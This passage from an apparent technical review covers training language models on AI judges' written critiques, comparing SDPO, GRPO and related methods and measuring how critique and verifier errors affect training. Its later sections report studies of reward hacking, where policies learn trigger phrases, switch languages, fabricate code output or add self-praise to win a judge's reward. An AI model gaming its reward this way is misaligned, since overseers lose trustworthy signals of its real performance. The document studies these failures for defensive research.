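The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In their example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and Qwen3-8B writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. A range in Python stops just before its second number, so this list includes *n*. The feedback, "Don't include n," contains no corrected code and doesn't point to any part of the answer. The self-teacher's probabilities still stay close to the policy's over most of the answer and differ where the range has to end earlier.

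Suppose the policy, after writing `n`, gave the plus sign a probability of 0.60 and the closing bracket 0.40, and the feedback changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. (These figures are invented.) The advantages are then

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60} = -2.48, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.40} = 0.87$$

This position adds 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.40 × 0.87 = 1.14 to the loss, while positions where the two sets of probabilities match add nothing. Under GRPO, if this answer failed and two of the eight answers in its group passed, every token would get the same −0.25, including the function's name and all the correct code.

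SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens the policy didn't write, so it can handle omissions. The ankle answer contains no wrong words, but the critique should make the self-teacher more likely to begin a warning after the dose. To save memory, the software tracks only the policy's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together. If the first word of a warning is too unlikely to be among those 100, much of the signal is lost.

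The critique affects the update only through the model's own reading of it. A model that can't work out which line a comment refers to will produce advantages that are near zero or in the wrong place. This fits the findings that SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size and that SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The update also doesn't check whether the comment is true, so a false remark about the dose would probably make the correct number less likely. The accuracy of critiques, which the next section covers, therefore matters more here than in MulFeRL.

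### What SDPO's coding result depends on

Hübotter and colleagues' main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The feedback was error messages and failed tests from running the code, not critiques from an AI judge. When another response in the same group had solved the problem, the self-teacher usually received that solution as well.

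A further experiment varied what the self-teacher saw:

| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from the policy's own group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 44.5% |

These runs stopped after 60 steps, so they aren't strictly comparable with GRPO's 41.2%, but there is no sign that the written output alone beats it. Adding the written output to the correct solutions raised the score by 5.7 points. Identifying those solutions required reliable tests, which don't exist for a question like the one about the ankle, so there the trainer could offer only a response that the judge had approved.

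SDPO's improvement over GRPO came partly from giving each token its own advantage and partly from the feedback itself. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each answer, so that all its tokens got the same value, as they do in GRPO, SDPO still did better than GRPO, but by less.

The self-teacher also has to change slowly or stay fixed. When it was always the latest copy of the policy, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping the self-teacher at the starting weights gave 48.8%, and updating it as a slow moving average of the policy gave 49.3%.

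Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that the coding runs used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with half of the tests held back during training. GRPO had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it measures how well each method learns a small set of problems. Their own experiments suggest that SDPO does best on small sets, since it learned faster than GRPO with up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind with 512.

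### Failures in mathematics

Kim and colleagues trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 14,000 mathematics problems. When the self-teacher saw a complete worked solution, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by about 40%. Training with GRPO instead raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

Their explanation follows from the advantage formula, which favors any token that the feedback makes more likely, even if that token doesn't help a model without the feedback. On 100 problems, the model used words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times per response without the solution and 9 times with it. A self-teacher given the solution therefore assigns these words a low probability, and the policy stops writing them. But the policy isn't given the solution and needs these words to catch its own mistakes. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues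 penalized the same words directly under GRPO. Accuracy fell again, though by less than under SDPO.

Other teams had similar problems. *STEPS* (2026) tried more than a dozen configurations of SDPO and a related method on long mathematical reasoning, using models of two sizes. Accuracy declined, and responses became shorter within 150 to 200 steps. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base, a model trained only on text prediction, fell to a score of zero within 20 steps.

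A worked solution reveals much more of the answer than most critiques do, so these failures may not carry over to critiques. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, argue that the harm grows with how directly the extra information implies the answer. They report a supporting experiment by Kara and Ersoy, in which the critic copied the policy's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the policy's own style. Self-distillation from these critiques beat self-distillation from reference solutions by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. A reference solution changed the self-teacher's probabilities throughout the response, even where the response was already right, while the critique changed them only at the errors. A trainer using SDPO should therefore ask the judge for a minimal correction rather than a reference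 solution.

### Self-distillation on critiques from a judge

Li and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison for a trainer with an AI judge, because they gave ordinary written critiques to SDPO, Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL alike. With critiques by GPT-4o, SDPO did about as well as GRPO without any, at 38.8% against 39.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.5% against 61.2% for Qwen3-4B. They also varied the critic for Qwen3-4B, for which GRPO's average of 61.2% is the figure to beat:

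| Critic | SDPO | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | 57.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The policy's own starting model | 60.1% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

SDPO and Critique-GRPO scored about three points lower with critiques from the weakest model than with no critiques, so text from a poor critic can be worse than a plain verdict. That critic neither helped nor hurt MulFeRL, as one would expect of a method that updates only after an answer checker confirms progress. In Critique-GRPO's step-by-step version, the critique's conclusion also sets the reward, which may explain why its score fell. Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and a better-tuned SDPO might have scored higher. Even so, the result is a reason to test SDPO against GRPO on a small scale before relying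 on SDPO with a judge's critiques.

All of these tests have right answers, and Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether SDPO can improve open-ended writing. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant of SDPO on two conversational tasks, the game of 20 Questions and customer service in a simulated shop, where the model talks to a customer and changes orders in a database. In 20 Questions, the variant won 10.4% of games with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 18.4% for GRPO. With the larger QwQ-32B, it won 26.8%, compared with 25.6% for GRPO. In customer service, it did worse than GRPO with both models. These results are weak evidence of how SDPO would handle a judge's remarks on an essay, because the variant's feedback consisted of four other attempts at the same task instead of critiques, and both tasks end in a checkable success or failure.

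### Critics that predict outcomes

A critique written at the end of a long conversation may not show which turn went wrong. Hong and colleagues train a critic to describe, after each action, what is likely to happen next. For example, if the model cancels an order without confirming the customer's identity, the critic might predict that the request will end in a breach of the shop's rules.

The critic learns by making its successive predictions consistent. At each step, it predicts the rest of the conversation. One turn later, the model combines what happened in that turn with a new prediction of what follows, and training moves the first prediction toward this better-informed one. Reinforcement learning has long trained numerical forecasts this way, and this method does the same with text. The critic then uses its predictions to critique the action, the policy revises the action in response,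 and fine-tuning teaches the policy to take the revised action on its first attempt. This last step is the same as in the oldest route, so the policy again learns from the critique through a revision.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this method completed 42% of the customer service tasks and won 26.0% of the games, compared with 32% and 18.4% for GRPO. With QwQ-32B, it completed 56% of the tasks, compared with 52% for the best conventional method. Results were mixed on mathematics problems, where the policy acts only once and there is no future to predict. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 56.2%, slightly below self-distillation at 57.1%. With QwQ-32B, it scored 72.7%, above self-distillation at 70.1% but below PPO, which did best at 73.4%.

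The written critiques predicted outcomes less accurately than a critic trained to predict a number directly. Hong and colleagues had another model convert each critique into a probability of success, and these probabilities explained 33% of the variance in the outcomes of held-out customer service conversations, compared with 41% for the numerical critic. But the written critiques could also be used to improve actions. When the researchers used the critic only to choose the best of several actions, without revising any, the smaller model completed 29% of the tasks, compared with 42% with revision.

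### Improving the prompt instead of the weights

Prompt optimization uses critiques without training the policy. A model reads the critiques of a batch of responses and rewrites the standing instruction that precedes every question. For medical questions, it might add "Name the people who should ask a doctor before taking the drug." The trainer tests the new instruction on other questions and keeps it if the responses improve. A person can read, correct or delete anything in the instruction, and a false remark does no lasting damage. But the instruction has to be short and general enough to suit every question, so it leaves out advice that applies to only one. The method can also only bring out abilities the policy already has.

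Keeping the feedback in the prompt has limits too. Hübotter and colleagues let Qwen3-8B make up to 2,750 attempts at each of nine programming problems that it almost never solved. In one condition, the prompt accumulated feedback on earlier attempts, dropping the oldest when space ran out. In another, SDPO used the feedback to update the weights after every 16 attempts. The share of runs that found a solution was 35.6% with the growing prompt, 53.2% with SDPO, and 41.5% with independent attempts that used no feedback. The same kind of feedback therefore helped when it was used for training but hurt when it was only kept in the prompt. The self-teacher could hardly solve these problems even when shown the feedback on one attempt, but it could still identify enough of what was wrong for the policy to improve.

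## Finding and limiting errors in written critiques

Fine-tuning on revisions and SDPO both use a critique without checking whether it is true, so a mistake in the text can end up in the policy. A critique can also go wrong in more ways than a score can. The only fault of the ankle answer is the missing warning, and a judge could mishandle it in at least five ways:

| Error | What the judge writes |
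|---|---|
| Invents a flaw | "The dose is too low. Double it." |
| Misses a flaw | "Correct and complete." |
| Names a trivial flaw | "The dose should have its own paragraph." |
| Gives a wrong fix | "The warning about blood thinners is missing. Tell those people to take half the dose." |
| Contradicts its verdict | "The warning is missing", followed by a pass on "states the warning" |

The first error shows why a wrong critique can do more harm than a wrong verdict. If the judge fails a correct answer, GRPO makes the whole answer somewhat less likely but doesn't favor any particular dose in its place. If the judge writes that the dose should be doubled, a reviser will probably double it, and fine-tuning will teach the policy that dangerous dose.

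A wrong critique is easier to catch than a wrong pass-or-fail verdict. Anyone with the package leaflet can check a critique's claim about a medicine's dose in a minute, while a bare fail leaves the reader to judge the whole answer again. This advantage disappears if the reader can't check the claim. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of model-written code reviews, that people may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims.

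### What each error costs in training

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, measured the cost of three kinds of error separately. Trained annotators wrote critiques of machine-written video captions, and a model revised the captions accordingly. This produced about 20,000 sets of caption, critique and corrected caption, of which 5,000 were kept for testing. Language models then damaged the critiques in one way at a time, and Cen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on each version. The model learned to write captions, to write critiques and to recognize the better of two captions. The scores for captions and critiques measure overlap in wording with human references, and chance is 50% for choosing between captions:

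| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choosing the better caption | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Fix removed, problem still named | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| One correction removed | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| One false point added or substituted | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro without the video | 10.9 | 44.5% | 21.1 |

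False points did the most harm. Training on captions alone gave a caption score of 12.0, so false points removed nearly all of the gain from adding critiques and preference labels.

The ranking of the three errors is less certain than the finding that all of them do harm. When a critique made only one point, the instruction for removing a correction replaced the whole critique with a statement that the caption was accurate. The same happened to critiques that consisted only of suggestions when the fix was removed. Both versions therefore contain some false approvals, which are worse than an omission or a missing fix. The damaged share of each critique also depended on its length, since one false point is half of a two-point critique and a tenth of a ten-point one.

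Ordinary human mistakes also lowered the caption score. The annotators' critiques gave a score of 14.8 before a second reviewer corrected them, 3.4 points below the final version. Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than human critiques with the fix removed. This is a reason for caution about AI critics, but a limited one, because the model dates from 2025 and the scores favor the annotators' style of wording.

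Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, provide a cleaner test of what a fix adds. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each of a set of answers by OpenAI's o3, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code, and write true feedback about it at three levels of detail. Two models then revised the answers:

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash |
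|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 86% |
| Only that something is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

Telling the weaker reviser what was wrong helped, and also telling it the fix helped about as much again. The stronger reviser could usually work out the fix by itself. Someone training a small policy should therefore ask the judge for a concrete correction and check that it is right.

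### Flaws found and flaws invented

A judge that reports more problems will usually find more real ones, but it will also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues documented this trade-off with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they trained to review code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, so they knew which bugs a good critique should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced human reviewers did. But critic models that more often reported bugs that didn't exist were also more likely to catch real ones, and longer critiques contained more trivial complaints.

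They made the trade-off adjustable by sampling many critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Each critique is ranked by *r* + λ*n*, where *r* is a reward model's score for the critique, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and λ sets how much each comment adds. In a hypothetical example, one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, and another makes four comments and scores 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the shorter critique ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.0. With λ = 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.8 against 1.6. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than the model alone did at any setting of λ. They caught about as many bugs and left in fewer invented ones, mostly by deleting comments.

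Even when models from 2025 and 2026 rarely invent flaws, they still miss many. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models noticed faulty premises in users' requests for recommendations, using a sound and a faulty version of each of 400 requests. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound versions and noticed the problem in 49% of the faulty ones. At these rates, if 5% of requests were faulty, 83% of the objections would be justified. The rates may not apply to critiques of a policy's responses, because the test covered only users' requests.

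The trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms also persists for subtle errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked legal citations, some of which had been altered. They caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hardest alterations in court opinions. No model combined a high detection rate on the hard cases with few false alarms, and stronger prompting increased both detections and false alarms.

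An automatic count of invented flaws can be far too high if it treats every point missing from an incomplete reference list as false. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which has models identify unstated limitations of scientific papers, examined 100 points that matched nothing on the experts' lists. Only 13 were factually wrong. Another 40 were correct but more specific than the experts' entries, 27 were plausible, and 20 repeated limitations that the papers already stated. An audit should therefore have people read a sample of the unmatched points.

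The right balance between finding real flaws and avoiding false points depends on how the critique is used. McAleese and colleagues did not determine the best balance because that would take a separate training run for every setting. A cautious judge seems safer for SDPO and for fine-tuning on unchecked revisions. MulFeRL can use a judge that finds more real flaws but also makes more false points, because it has an answer checker.

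### Verdict before or after the critique

When a judge gives both a critique and a verdict, their order matters. Putting the critique first seems sensible, because the judge can then reason before it decides. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested this by training policies on verdicts that came before a critique, after one or without one. The averages below are over two policies and four tests, on a scale from 0 to 1:

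| Judge's output | Policy score with Qwen2.5-3B as judge | Policy score with GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| Verdict only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |

Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in all eight settings with the 3B judge and four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. With GPT-OSS-20B, the order made almost no difference on average. In a further experiment with a 7B model as both policy and judge, verdict-first training scored 0.001 to 0.009 higher than critique-first training on three of four tests, but 0.035 lower on the fourth.

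The results only partly support the study's hypothesis that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then anchor its verdict on it. A model writes its output in order, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't influence it. If anchoring were the whole explanation, verdicts without a critique should have worked as well as verdicts followed by one. With the 3B judge, they did worse in seven of eight settings and tied in the other. Perhaps a judge decides differently when it must justify its verdict, or perhaps some of the gap is noise.

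Better discrimination between responses doesn't explain the gain either. With the 3B judge, putting the verdict first increased the share of tied rewards in all four combinations of policy and subject. It also made the judges more lenient, with fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

In seven of eight settings, critiques also agreed with their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. A larger model checked this by reading each critique and deciding whether it supported the verdict. A trainer can use the same check to discard contradictory judgments, but agreement doesn't show that either part is right. For example, a judge may pass an answer that lacks the warning and then write that the warning is there. Putting the verdict first is still a reasonable default when a weak judge's verdict supplies the reward. The study did not train policies on the critiques, so it doesn't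 show which order produces better text for SDPO or revision.

### Critics trained on the revisions they lead to

A trainer can also improve the critic itself. One approach is to reward critiques that people or models like, but a well-written critique may be of little use to the policy. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, instead reward a critique for the revisions it leads to. In their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), a model revises the response *y*₀ several times using the critique *c*. The critique's reward is

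$$U(c) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y_j, y_0)$$

where *s* is 1 if a judge prefers revision *y*ⱼ to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Each critique led to five revisions, and the judge compared each one with the original in both orders. If eight of these ten comparisons favored the revision, one was a tie and one favored the original, the critique would earn 0.85.

With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the critic, this training raised accuracy after revision from 25.4% to 32.3% on MATH and from 58.1% to 71.0% on GSM8K. A critic trained on a model's preferences between critiques reached only 21.9% and 60.8%. Both tests have correct answers, so the gains can't come from the judge's preferences.

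Human preferences also showed that a critique's appeal is a poor guide to its usefulness. In a comparison of 200 responses, people preferred RCO's critiques to those of the preference-trained critic by 38% to 29.5%, with the rest tied. They preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%.

An improved revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, however. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, had Qwen3-8B revise its own writing with different kinds of feedback. The starting score was 72.33 out of 100:

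| Feedback | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| A critique of this text | 2.78 |

Trying again without a critique would have produced about a third of the gain seen with the right critique, much as extra attempts accounted for part of Critique-GRPO's gain. Critiques written for another text led to worse results than no critique. A plausible but false remark could do more damage than a mismatched critique, because the reviser may be less likely to ignore it.

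A critique may also be correct but too hard for the policy to carry out. When Kim and colleagues replaced an 8B critic with a 32B one, a judge rated the critiques slightly higher, but Qwen3-8B followed them less closely. The smaller critic's feedback on a martial arts story was to add a rival and a stronger mentor, and the policy mostly did so. The larger critic's feedback was to redesign the symbolism, motives, climax and ending together, and the policy carried out only fragments of the redesign.

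Their reward therefore depends on the whole exchange. A judge reads the original, the critique and the revision, then gives a single score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed it and whether that aspect improved. The 2.78-point gain in the table came from an 8B critic trained this way. A critic rewarded only for better revisions produced a 2.11-point gain, and an untrained 120B critic produced a 1.49-point gain.

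Kim and colleagues then trained the policy to prefer the improved revisions to its original texts. Its first attempts scored 75.96 with the new critic and 75.63 with the critic rewarded only for better revisions, a much smaller difference than the one between single revisions. Alternating the training of critic and policy for three rounds, so that the critic could adapt to the policy's new weaknesses, raised the score to 76.72. People preferred the policy from alternating training on 36 of 50 prompts and the policy from a single round on 5.

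### When the judge overlooks the fix

Both methods still depend on a judge to recognize an improvement. Kim and colleagues compared their judge with Claude Opus 4.8, and the two agreed on 77.9% of the pairs of critiques that neither rated a tie. But models can agree because they make the same errors, as the panels of judges described earlier showed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such an error by using planted mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote revisions with and without feedback on how to fix the mistake. It fixed the mistake 95.6% of the time with feedback and 86.3% of the time without it. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions directly, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

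That preference could be legitimate when both revisions fixed the mistake and the one made without feedback was better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore limited the comparison to the 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the mistake. The judge chose that revision in 54.6% of them, and in 80.9% of 574 such cases when the weaker Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions.

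The judge could recognize the mistakes under easier conditions. When it compared the original answers with corrupted copies that were otherwise nearly identical, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without feedback made more changes to style and fewer to substance. As a result, a polished revision that still contains the mistake can beat a plainer one that corrects it.

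Judges also seem more likely to miss mistakes that they couldn't have fixed themselves. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the mistake. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same mistake without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so. A reward based on pairwise preferences may therefore be least reliable for mistakes that the judge needs feedback to fix, which are the ones where critiques are most valuable.

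Results from real conversations were similar. Gemini 3 Flash's revisions resolved 89% of users' complaints when it had the user's feedback and 70% when it did not, but the judge again preferred the revisions made without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge chose it 34% of the time. These results are weaker evidence because an AI judge also decided which complaints were resolved, and its chance-corrected agreement with a person was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted mistakes. The experiments did not train a critic, so it is unknown how much this bias would distort RCO.

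### Checking a critique point by point

The judge's task is easier if the trainer asks whether the revision fixed the named problem and whether it broke anything else, rather than which revision is better. For the ankle answer, the judge would first check whether the new version tells people on blood thinners to ask a doctor. This works only if the problem was real. If the critique said to double the dose, a judge checking whether the policy followed that instruction would approve the result.

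The trainer should check each point in a critique before anyone acts on it. The critic can make this easier by quoting the passage it objects to, or naming the requirement the response omits, and stating the correction. Software can discard any quotation that doesn't appear in the response. A second model then receives one point at a time, with a reference source if there is one, and judges separately whether the problem exists, whether it matters and whether the correction is right.

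In the earlier audit example, the judge made 60 points, of which 45 were valid, and found 30 of 50 flaws. Suppose the second model rejects 80% of the false points and 10% of the valid ones. About 40 valid points and 3 false ones remain, which raises the valid share from 75% to 93%. The share of flaws found falls from 60% to about 54% at worst. As with panels of judges, the second model should come from a different model family or have information that the critic lacked.

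To measure these rates, the trainer can plant known flaws in some good responses, leave others unchanged, and count how many planted flaws the critic misses and how many flaws it invents in the unchanged responses. Planted flaws can differ from natural ones, though. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert were, on average, more severe than the policy's own bugs and harder for people to spot. The test set should therefore also include mistakes that people have found in the current policy's responses.

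## Keeping the signal sound while the policy is optimized against it

An audit measures a judge on existing responses, but training then changes the responses. The policy writes more of whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, so the error rate can rise even if the judge stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That comparison used different models, not one policy in training, but a policy that improves would change in the same direction.

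Suppose the policy answers 30% of questions correctly, and 2% of its responses, right and wrong alike, contain a phrase that makes the judge pass them. An audit would find a false acceptance rate of 2% and no false rejections, so the factor 1 − *a* − *b* would be 0.98. But a response with the phrase always passes, while one without it passes 30% of the time, so the phrase raises the expected reward by 0.70. About one in seven groups of eight responses contains the phrase, which is often enough for the policy to learn it. As the phrase spreads, the false acceptance rate rises toward 100%, until every response passes and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. A judge that passed 30% of wrong answers at random would look far worse in the audit, but it would favor no particular behavior and would mostly just slow training.

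Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition under which accepted errors spread. They divide responses into correct ones (*G*), wrong ones that the judge accepts (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*), and assume that the judge never rejects a correct response. Let *p* be the share of responses that the judge accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. In idealized training with tiny, noise-free steps, the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses changes as

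$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

Each *s* is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that group more likely. The first term is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. For example, answers about the ankle that state the warning probably sound more cautious than answers that omit it. If the policy learns the cautious tone faster than the medical fact, it will write "Always be careful with medicines" more often than the real warning. The first term can also be negative, in which case learning the task makes accepted errors less common. This may be why the weak programming tests described earlier did little harm. The second term is never negative and grows with *q*, so accepted errors that are already common tend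 to become more common.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added known errors to a perfect checker to see the effect of each. They trained two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower rise, similar end |
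| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar end |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the error-free level |
| Accepts close answers only if too high, or only if too low | Worse than accepting both, with collapse in some runs |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the error-free level |
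| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy for three of these conditions: 85.6% with the error-free checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The results for close answers are the clearest evidence that an error rate can't predict the outcome of training. A checker that accepted close answers on only one side of the right one accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start than a checker that accepted them on both sides, yet it trained a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate. With the two-sided checker, the false acceptance rate was nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every response passed.

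The false rejections did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to use repetitive English words, which confused the language-identification software.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policy answered differently with each. A policy that learned to begin with "Certainly" still worked through the arithmetic, mostly correctly. A policy that learned to write "python" produced code it could not run and then made up the output. To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a perfect judge would give to all responses containing a trigger. This average, *C*, is positive if those responses tend to be better than the rest of their group and negative if they tend to be worse. In runs with many three-word phrases as triggers,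 common phrases with a negative *C* led to collapse, and those with a positive *C* led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive *C* spread along with the correct answers they accompanied, while those with a negative *C* usually died out. A low initial error rate therefore does not protect the policy, but the policy has to produce the trigger often enough to learn from it.

Training longer didn't help, but occasionally using the perfect checker did. When it was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the trigger usually stayed in the responses, and the policy learned to combine it with correct work.

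These were planted errors in one arithmetic task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with language models as judges. They added a bonus to the judge's reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain layout or praise of itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, and the exploitation became visible between steps 68 and 478. On an instruction-following dataset, this happened at step 116 for the words, 301 for the layout and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the results for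 *C*, in that a policy learns a trigger sooner if the trigger already accompanies good work.

Rewarding self-praise also hurt performance on the intended task. Training on health questions raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with one.

Judges with no planted errors can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted those words as an answer. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs with the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses, so a single successful run doesn't show that a judge is safe.

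### Training the grader on critiques or on scores

If the policy's responses keep changing, the grader has to keep learning about them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Ye and Benton, tests how to do this when good judgments are scarce. An *expert* writes a critique and a score for a limited number of responses. A weaker *proxy* grader, based on the same model as the policy, learns from these judgments and supplies the reward for every response in training. At intervals, the expert judges new responses from the current policy, and the proxy learns from those judgments before training continues.

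There were two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed project in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of that gain each method recovered, and with how many fewer expert judgments:

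| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| From a rubric in its prompt, rewritten during training | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on critiques and scores, with less data | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| By fine-tuning on critiques and scores, with more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

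Rewriting the prompt helped mainly in the first round. After that, the policy had adapted to the proxy, and no new rubric restored the proxy's judgment to its initial level. For Haiku 4.5, the rubrics did no better than the plain grading prompt.

Ye and Benton then varied the feedback used to train the proxy for the stories. One version learned only from the expert's scores, through an output layer that gives a single number. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon fell again. Another version learned from the critiques without the scores. Ye and Benton showed Qwen3-8B a story with the expert's critique and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and trained the proxy to produce the rest from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of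 the gain, as much as learning from critiques and scores together. It used 3,000 expert judgments at the start and 1,500 per update, compared with 20,000 and 10,000 for the scores-only version.

This is the most direct evidence that critiques train a more robust grader than scores do, but some of the advantage may come from written reasoning. The proxy trained on critiques reasoned in writing before giving a score, while the scores-only proxy gave a number immediately. Testing a proxy that reasons in writing but learns only from the expert's scores would help separate the effect of the critiques from that of the reasoning. The comparison also covers only the stories, each method had one or two runs, and a language model stood in for the expert. A human expert's critiques might be less consistent or harder for a small model to learn from.

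An audit at the start of training can miss differences between proxies that appear later. In a further experiment, Ye and Benton trained the original policy separately against the proxy from each successive round. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's responses, but after several hundred steps the later proxies agreed better. Those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, while the one from the first round, which was built using only the original policy's responses, did not.

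### How policies exploit rubrics

A checklist gives the policy several judgments to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Three frontier models checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and computed the weighted share that all three rejected.

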